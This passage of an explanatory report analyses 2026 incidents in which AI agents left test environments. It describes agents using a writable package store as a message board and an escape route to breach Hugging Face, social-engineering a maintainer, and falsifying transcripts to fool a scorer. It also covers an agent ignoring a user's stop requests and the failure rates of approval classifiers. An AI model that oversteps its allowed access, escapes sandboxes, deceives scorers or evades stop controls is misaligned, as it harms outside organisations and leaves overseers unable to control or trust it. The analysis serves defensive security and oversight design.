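If n agents can all read and write one store, each can send to n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) possible sender-receiver pairs. For 1,200 agents, that is 1,200 × 1,199 = 1,438,800 pairs. If each agent has its own store, there are none. Twelve groups of 100 agents, with one store per group, have 12 × 100 × 99 = 118,800 pairs, about 8% as many as with a single store. If the agents run one after another, information can pass only from earlier runs to later ones, which halves the single-store total to 719,400.

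These are possible pairs, and most may never exchange anything, but the count shows how much a small configuration choice can change. Making a shared store read-only for the agents also reduces the count to zero, while still letting them fetch whatever the company puts there.

A shared store matters most when an agent finds something that later agents can use. An agent normally starts each task without the context of earlier ones, so whatever it discovered is lost when the run ends. A store can preserve it. Suppose 100 agents run one after another on the same task, and each has a 1% chance of finding a way past a restriction on its own. With separate stores, an average of one run will have the discovery. If each finder writes it down and all later runs read it, run k has it with probability 1 − 0.99^k, and the expected number of runs that have it is

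Σ (1 − 0.99^k) for k = 1 to 100 ≈ 37.

The chance that at least one agent finds a method of crossing the limit is about 63% whether or not the agents share a store, but sharing increases the number of agents that can use the method. Testers who run agents separately may therefore underestimate how often the same agents would cross a limit when they share a store.

Memory creates a similar channel between sessions of one agent. Suppose an assistant with no access to private data reads a web page and saves a note. In the next session, it has access to customer records and email, and it opens the note and treats it as the company's own file. The first session has Meta's properties A and C, and the second appears to have B and C. Each complies with the Rule of Two, yet an instruction from the web page can reach an agent that can steal the records. OpenAI advises companies to isolate and review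 persistent context. The harness could label the note as untrusted because it came from an untrusted source, and the second session would then count as having all three properties.

### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI's July 2026 evaluation involved channels into, out of and between agents. Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which agents solve hacking challenges.

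AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. They did not need to, because the connection they used to download tools also let them open accounts, publish code and contact strangers.

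The open connection exposed the agents to real people and projects that resembled parts of the simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because names and keywords happened to match. The agent said in its reasoning that GitHub, the code-hosting service, was probably real, but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI says the evidence about what the agent believed is mixed.

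The agent used outward channels to try to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also contacted people through an online file-transfer service, one of the unlabelled routes that an open connection provides. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on human vigilance.

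The runs were supposed to be independent, but all of them could read any public website and many could write to one, so one run could leave information for another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used them. According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs' summary of AISI's technical report, one of these agents was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the channel also connected models from different developers.

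Ten of the 122 runs (about 8%) went out of scope, but that is not the chance that a separate run would have done so, because some runs inherited accounts from others. AISI says that the 19 actions formed a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained line of activity.

Commentators disagreed about how surprising the behaviour was. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising", given the open network and the disabled filters. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously because agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes that looked useful.

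AISI cites both the set-up and the agents' persistence in explaining why they went out of scope. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. They had no specific instructions to avoid social engineering or limit their internet use, because AISI had not thought these clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

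The agents could read untrusted pages (A) and act on the internet (C), but were cut off from AISI's other systems. This roughly matches Meta's combination of A and C, so the Rule of Two would have allowed it. The rule protects the user's data and systems from an attacker, but here the agents themselves acted against outsiders.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, contacted the people affected and began arranging an independent review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. By the time of iTnews' report, it had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

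For future tests, AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its cyber ranges. It says all its other evaluations already had them. Staff will also have to justify internet access each time, monitoring will be able to block actions during a run, and additional checks will confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. The network controls affect the communication channels most directly. Agents don't need an account or permission to publish in order to download a tool, so the controls could let them fetch approved files but not post or upload anything. Agents would then be unable to contact the maintainer or use the shared store that connected the runs. They could still send data out in the addresses they request, unless AISI also restricts which addresses they can compose.

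## Sandboxes, networks and shared services

AISI had deliberately given its agents an open internet connection. Companies that test agents on hacking tasks more often try to cut them off from outside systems with a sandbox, an environment that limits what programs inside it can reach. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during tests that their developers thought were isolated. In OpenAI's best-known case, the network blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents got out through a package service that their sandboxes shared. In the other cases, the connection was open from the start.

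### What a sandbox leaves shared

Engineers usually build a sandbox from containers or virtual machines. The host machine's operating system gives the programs in a container their own view of files, processes and network connections. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can expose them all. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that separates the virtual machine from its host.

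An agent can do little useful work in complete isolation, because it may need to install software or download a file. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes how the company's research environment met these needs. Each training or test run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and a browser. The containers fetched packages (ready-made pieces of software) from internal stores instead of public sites. One store was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. Some runs could also read web pages through a cache that applied central rules. Connections like these mean that separate runs can still share several things, including the package stores and the cache.

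| Shared part | Why runs share it | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Host machine | Many runs fit on one machine | One run can reach the others through a flaw in the host |
| Network route | Agents need certain approved services | Whatever those services can reach in turn |
| Package store | Agents need to install software | Files and messages can pass between runs |
| Cache | Repeated downloads are slow | One run can receive content that another supplied |
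| Cloud identity | Machines need the company's cloud services | Everything that identity may read or change |

OpenAI's agents eventually exploited every part on this list. On 19 July, for example, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over the machine running a container. The same day, agents used cloud credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. Ten days earlier, an agent had begun placing its own software in Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted test image, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded it.

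An engineer who maps a sandbox's network has to follow each route through the services along it. Let D(x) be the set of systems that x can connect to directly. If an agent can make a service s send requests for it, the agent's reach grows from D(sandbox) to

D(sandbox) ∪ D(s),

and it grows again if a system in D(s) will also forward requests.

In the runs without internet access, the sandbox could still reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet because it downloaded packages from public sites. If a flaw lets an agent choose what such a service downloads, the service becomes a confused deputy: it uses its own internet access on behalf of an agent that has none. A firewall around the sandbox cannot prevent this because the outgoing request comes from Artifactory. The connection between a sandbox and such a service is therefore a trust boundary, where the receiving system should check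 data and requests before relying on them.

### The boundary in the prompt and the boundary in the network

Only the network configuration can block an agent's internet access. An agent that is told in its prompt that it has no access may still have it, because the person who writes the prompt may not be the one who configures the network.

| What the prompt says | What the network allows | What can follow |
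|---|---|---|
| No internet access | No connection | The agent cannot get out, and its instructions are accurate |
| No internet access | Open connection | The agent can reach real systems and may take them for part of the exercise |
| Internet for downloads only | Open connection | The model's own restraint is the only limit |
| Nothing | No connection | The agent may spend its effort looking for a way out |

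Telling an agent that it has no internet access when it does can be worse than leaving the connection open and saying nothing, because it removes a reason for caution. An agent that would normally stop at a real company's login page then has grounds to think the page is simulated.

After OpenAI disclosed its breach on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it set no limits on where Claude could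 look. The environment, which the testing company Irregular ran, was in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection at the time.

In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which exposed credentials for more of that company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

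The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these differences because the runs were not a controlled comparison.

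Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. This is partly reasonable, because closing the connection would have prevented all six break-ins. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued in two runs after recognising the system as real. It also continued in the other two, where it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

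Anthropic also thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. Such a list is worth including, but GPT-6 Astra had one in AISI's tests and still occasionally attacked simulated outside targets.

### The same fault at several companies

In early August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular said the incident "did not involve a sandbox escape". It called the cause "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. Griffin and Metz also report that OpenAI's models had used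 a misconfigured test environment to break into an institution's website, separately from the Hugging Face breach. A person familiar with the matter told them that the website break-in happened in the same Irregular evaluation.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its model Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May during a test by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that one of the companies shared its name with a fictional target, and that Gemini guessed a password there. It entered the other two with credentials found in public repositories. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had treated the sites as within the scope of the test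 and that Google had made sure the three companies knew.

According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini stopped itself each time, and that the company did not need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Stopping probably limited the damage, but by then the boundary between the test and the outside world had already failed and Gemini had entered protected systems.

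Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April, and ETV Bharat reports that Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. The fault therefore seems to have lasted about three months. Anthropic says that testing every route to the internet before the evaluation, or monitoring the logs during it, could have revealed the fault sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so their own detection was no substitute for these checks.

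A tester could probably have found the open connection by trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox. The same test would not have revealed a problem in the OpenAI sandboxes whose agents attacked Hugging Face, because the sandbox network blocked direct connections as intended.

### A writable store and tasks that agents could not finish

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI traces the breach of its systems to events that began in April. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, focuses on 7 to 13 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days working on it at OpenAI's premises.

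The earliest condition in the chain was a package store, Artifactory, that agents could write to. OpenAI had given many runs the same Artifactory credential so that agents could install software, but the credential also let them upload files. The first known file from an agent dates from 20 April.

In May, some agents had a reason to use this opening because OpenAI had unintentionally given them training tasks they could not complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day, and the store gradually became a message board.

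OpenAI says that the agents needed no vulnerability to exchange messages. The credential already permitted it, so this action was in A_exec(s), the set of actions open to the agents, from the beginning. The impossible tasks gave agents a motive to look for help, but they were not an enabling condition, because agents could have left notes without them.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. This was possible because Artifactory had its own internet connection and agents could influence where it connected. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

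Some other runs had a second route, because they were permitted to read the web through the central cache. Agents in those runs found six Hugging Face user tokens that their owners had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository. This was possible because the route provided for reading also carried write requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the later breach.

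The research model that did most of the damage in July was in training while the message board and the way out were available. OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning and found that its out-of-scope probing of infrastructure had increased during one training run. The model had sometimes been rewarded for such probing. This is a reason to treat an open route in training as more serious than a one-off lapse, because the model may learn to look for similar routes elsewhere, even after engineers close that one. The review does not prove, however, that the open routes caused the increase.

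### The June alert and the July repair

The agents in the next stage were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do.

On 26 June, agents in this test used the shared credential to gain administrator access. They could do this because Artifactory did not properly check a request for higher privileges. The agents then created their own administrator accounts, so their access no longer depended on the credential OpenAI had issued.

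OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity in Artifactory continued for another week and brought the service down late on 4 July.

The outage led to a closer look, and on 5 July responders found signs that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. Hacking evaluations resumed the following day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

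| Condition in June | State after the repair |
|---|---|
| Runs hold a shared credential for the store | Removed from new runs |
| A flaw in the store gives administrator access | OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths |
| Agents can leave text that other agents can read | Still possible by another means |
| The store can connect to the internet for an agent | Still possible through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about |

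Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent used it to reach an outside address. The service had refused three such attempts by agents on 6 July, so an engineer who read the log on 7 July could have concluded that the repair had worked.

### From the package store to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its new ExploitGym runs and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But according to METR, the agents could start a new message board using only the permissions needed to install packages. METR understands that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Removing the old credential therefore left in place the condition that allowed the agents to communicate.

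On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, a route the controls did not cover.

The next condition was outside OpenAI. A public dataset contained 14 Hugging Face user credentials that still worked and gave write access to the platform. An agent found them on 10 July and posted them on the board, where agents in other runs could use them.

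On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets to Hugging Face that exploited flaws in the servers that process users' files. These servers also held production credentials, so a fault in handling one file could expose much more than that file. The credentials and the servers' own identities gave the agents access to further systems. In under 13 hours, agents went from running commands on one server to having administrative access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access, they had run code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

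METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. It counts about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of those used the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had launched, but most agents that were already active on the board joined the attack. METR looked at 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% quickly took part. They recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help other agents. The board's influence is only part of the explanation for the 90% rate, because most agents that found the board had already been looking for ways to cheat.

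Impossible tasks were again an important motive. OpenAI reports that its 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The two reports describe the agents' aim differently. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in an unintended way. The agents went to great lengths to get around this check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched it on. The disagreement matters to anyone trying to change the model's behaviour, but the same routes were open to the agents on either account.

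OpenAI learned of its part in the breach indirectly. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by Artifactory identities. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

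### Which change would have broken the chain

The July repair is the closest thing to a test of this question. OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the known flaws, but agents were on the internet again within two days, so removing the credential was not enough to keep them off.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented the outage. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began on or after 7 July, so to prevent that attack, OpenAI would also have had to keep its hacking tests off until it had dealt with Artifactory. A shorter stop would have helped only if it had led to a better repair.

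If agents had been able to read from Artifactory but not write to it, they could not have used it as a message board. This would have made the attack harder, since METR believes that agents used the board to do things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. However, at least one agent evidently got out without a new board after the repair, because the first successful connection to the internet came about 16 hours before the first known message on one.

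OpenAI could also have made the agents less likely to use the open routes. Removing impossible tasks would have removed much of their reason to use them, but such tasks are hard to recognise in advance. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions from its commercial products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. If that reduction had applied evenly, it would have cut 1,200 agents to about 12, and a single agent could still find the exposed credentials and pass them on.

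The strongest candidate for a fix is to remove the internet connection of the package store, Artifactory. OpenAI could have stocked it with approved packages and blocked all its outgoing requests. Artifactory was the main route to the internet, and every action against Hugging Face needed such a route. Agents that took over a disconnected store could not have used it to reach another company. The drawback is that a person has to add each new package, and tasks that need a missing one fail until somebody does. After the breach, OpenAI went further and removed Artifactory from this environment.

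Hugging Face could have protected itself by cancelling the exposed credentials or by processing users' files on machines without production secrets. The agents would still have had internet access, though, and could have tried other organisations.

Cutting off the package store might not have been enough. OpenAI calls Artifactory the agents' "principal" way out, so there may have been others, and persistent agents would have kept looking. On 19 July, agents used cloud credentials to create new entry points between the internet and OpenAI's systems. Agents without a working package store might have reached that stage by another route or given up.

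The evidence has other limits. OpenAI chose the period METR examined and could redact non-public information, although METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes a loss. Most transcripts are missing a small amount of activity, and agents falsified parts of about 7% of all transcripts while testing ways to deceive the scorer. METR had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and cannot rule out that the model's account was misleading. METR also does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, so it is unclear how much further they would have gone.

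METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### When one weakness defeats two controls

OpenAI concludes that companies should protect each security objective with several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each fail 10% of the time. The chance that both fail is

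Pr(both fail) = Pr(sandbox fails) × Pr(firewall fails | sandbox fails).

If the failures are independent, this is 10% × 10% = 1%. The result changes if the same event can defeat both controls. Let c be the probability of such an event, and assume that the remaining failures are independent. Each control still fails 10% of the time in total, so the chance that both fail is

c + (0.1 − c)² / (1 − c).

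| Chance of an event that defeats both | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

At c = 5%, the second control roughly halves the risk instead of reducing it tenfold. At c = 10%, it doesn't reduce the risk at all, even though a diagram of the system shows two controls.

Artifactory was a weakness of this kind. OpenAI had separated each container from its host and controlled the network independently. On 9 July, the network controls held after a virtual machine failed. But both layers allowed the agent to contact Artifactory, which had its own route out. A second firewall with the same exception would not have closed that route.

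The same weakness can undermine both prevention and detection. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder who could use those credentials to interfere with the tool would have made the intrusion harder to detect.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have separate safety teams, but in the Irregular tests all four relied on the same supplier's environments, and one configuration problem gave their models internet access. Anthropic believed there was no internet access and wrote this in its prompt, so the prompt was not an independent safeguard. The same belief probably made checking the connection seem unnecessary.

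Even with independent controls, a 1% risk in each run would produce about 100 escapes over 10,000 runs. Agents that search for weaknesses also make the original 10% hard to estimate, because they concentrate their attempts on the weakest control. OpenAI warns that agents may find and use a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

OpenAI's new design addresses some of these shared weaknesses. It requires virtual machines for high-risk runs and applies separate network controls at the sandbox and at the wider group of machines. Other restrictions are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact.

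An engineer can look for remaining shared weaknesses by assuming that the agent fully controls one service and checking which limits would still hold. If the agent controlled Artifactory in early July, apparently no other limit would have kept it off the internet. An engineer can run the same check on the host machine, the cache, each cloud identity and the monitoring system. OpenAI plans regular automated tests of its isolation, which are more likely to find such a route if some start inside the shared services as well as inside the sandbox.

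## Approval, monitoring and stopping an agent

Even when an agent is able to take an unauthorised action, a person or another program may be able to intervene. This oversight works only if that person or program receives a request or an alert, sees enough to judge the action, has the means and authority to stop it, and acts before its effect becomes final.

Approval, monitoring and stopping can each fail separately. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra asked for approval but received only an automated reply. Services Australia did not notice an OpenAI agent in its portal. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

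A user who notices a problem may have no working way to stop the agent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. A typed "stop" may only add text to the prompt, so a dependable stop control acts outside the model, by ending the harness process, revoking the credential or disconnecting the tool. It also has to cover sub-agents, queued jobs and any other credentials the agent can reach. In another case from the study, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent kept posting through another agent's account.

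### The timing test

Measured from the moment the agent begins an action, oversight can prevent the harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_stop < t_final,

where t_final is the time until the effect becomes irreversible. Suppose an assistant starts deleting 3,000 emails at five per second. Its user notices after two minutes, takes one minute to decide and needs five more to reach a computer and end the run. By then, eight minutes have passed and 2,400 emails are gone. If the mailbox keeps deleted mail for 30 days, t_final is 30 days and the user can restore all of it. If deletion is permanent, t_final is close to zero for each email, and the user has saved only the last 600.

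When an action needs approval in advance, the harness holds it until somebody answers, so the reviewer doesn't have to rush to prevent harm. Monitoring lets the action go ahead, so the reviewer has to intervene before it causes harm.

Many companies would probably be too slow to stop an agent that acts without authorisation. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey by the vendor Trellix, in which 600 security chiefs said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. The comparison is rough, because respondents attributed most insider incidents to people, not AI. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports on a survey that asked about agents. In it, 32% of organisations said they could detect and contain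 an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 55% needed hours and manual steps. Both vendors sell security products, and both surveys rely on what respondents believe about their own companies.

Noticing what an agent is doing can take much longer than stopping it. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing on the internet but only about an hour to stop them, so a faster stop button would have made almost no difference.

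### Asking before every action

In the simplest approval scheme, a person decides on each request for approval. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code originally had read-only access by default and needed the user's explicit approval to edit files or run commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

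Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One likely reason is that a reviewer almost never learns anything from reading carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything without looking makes the right choice 99.9% of the time.

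These results came from a company that was about to replace manual approval with its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers protecting their own code. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Frequent requests also lead people to switch off the review. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allow any program in a common language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If a project's own files select that mode, the current version starts the session with manual approval instead, according to the *Claude Code Complete User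 Handbook* (2026).

### Sorting actions by risk

A company can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding in advance which kinds of action need review. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier allows file reads, searches and other actions on a fixed safe list, along with anything covered by the user's narrower rules. The second allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can review and undo them with version control. The third sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and new sub-agents, to a classifier.

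Automatically approving routine classes of action saves reviewers from thousands of trivial decisions, but an action with serious effects can go unreviewed if its class is a poor guide to what it does. For example, a file inside a project may control a live server or list which resources to delete. If an agent edits that file, the harness treats the edit as routine, even though it would have sent a shell command with the same effect for review.

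### Letting a classifier decide

The classifier in auto mode is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results of its tools so that neither these explanations nor injected text can influence the decision to approve an action. But the classifier may then lack evidence it needs. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

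The check first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders only what the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to the user.

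Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) were the first to test this system independently, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was deliberately vague. They judged each of the 253 actions that changed something.

| Test | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
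|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff tool calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 253 | 81.0% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 17% and the 81% are compatible because the tasks were so different, as Ji and colleagues point out. Neither is a reliable estimate for a particular company. Anthropic's 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues chose only ambiguous tasks, which are presumably a minority of ordinary work.

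Their test does separate poor judgement from poor coverage. Let u be the share of dangerous actions that never reach the classifier, and m the share it misses among those it checks. The overall miss rate is

u + (1 − u) × m.

In the stress test, auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions overall, and its classifier missed 70.3% of those it checked. This implies that about 36% of the dangerous actions were never checked, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Even a perfect classifier would have missed these. The problem was worst in clean-up tasks, where 92.9% of dangerous actions got through. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that record the system's state. Delattre and colleagues cite the stress test for the finding that an agent can produce the same effect through a path that the gate doesn't evaluate.

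Vague consent explains many of the remaining misses. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might accept this as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Triage these tickets" is vague in the same way, and a human reviewer who had not written the request could easily make the same mistake.

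Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a pilot with Apollo Research, its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the classifier now handles ambiguous requests better.

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions, using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may account for some of the gap. The evidence supports replacing hurried manual approval with auto mode, but it does not show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

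### Showing the effect

Human reviewers and classifiers often have to judge a command from its text alone, which may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in isolation, then gives a separate model a short report of the files the command changed, the protected data it read and the connections it attempted.

To measure how much this report helps the approving model, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without the report, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With it, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The model had treated both versions as suspect without the report because it couldn't tell them apart.

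With the report, a weaker approving model also blocked far fewer harmless twins (4.9%, down from 53.9%), but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Better information helps little if the reviewer misreads it. The method also needs an isolated copy with no outside connections, because otherwise the trial run could have real effects, such as sending an email. A tool that detects the trial could behave well until the real run, and neither benchmark included such a tool.

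### Fewer, better requests

A classifier can reduce the number of actions a person has to review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At Anthropic's published error rates, the classifier would flag about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 safe ones, leaving the user 48 actions to review instead of 10,000. About one in six of those would deserve a refusal, so careful reading would be worthwhile.

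The benefit depends on how carefully the user reviews flagged actions. Two of the ten dangerous actions would go ahead without ever reaching the user. If the user approved flagged actions as readily as testers approved dangerous commands early in a session, about seven of the other eight would also go ahead. Anthropic's study did not test people on a short list of suspicious actions, so it is unknown how much better they would do. It would be safer to let the refusal stand unless the user gives a reason for overriding it.

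A person can also review a larger unit of work, such as a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, though they may reject them because they dislike the design and not because they see a danger. Approval covers only the steps in the plan, so the harness still has to detect when the agent departs from it.

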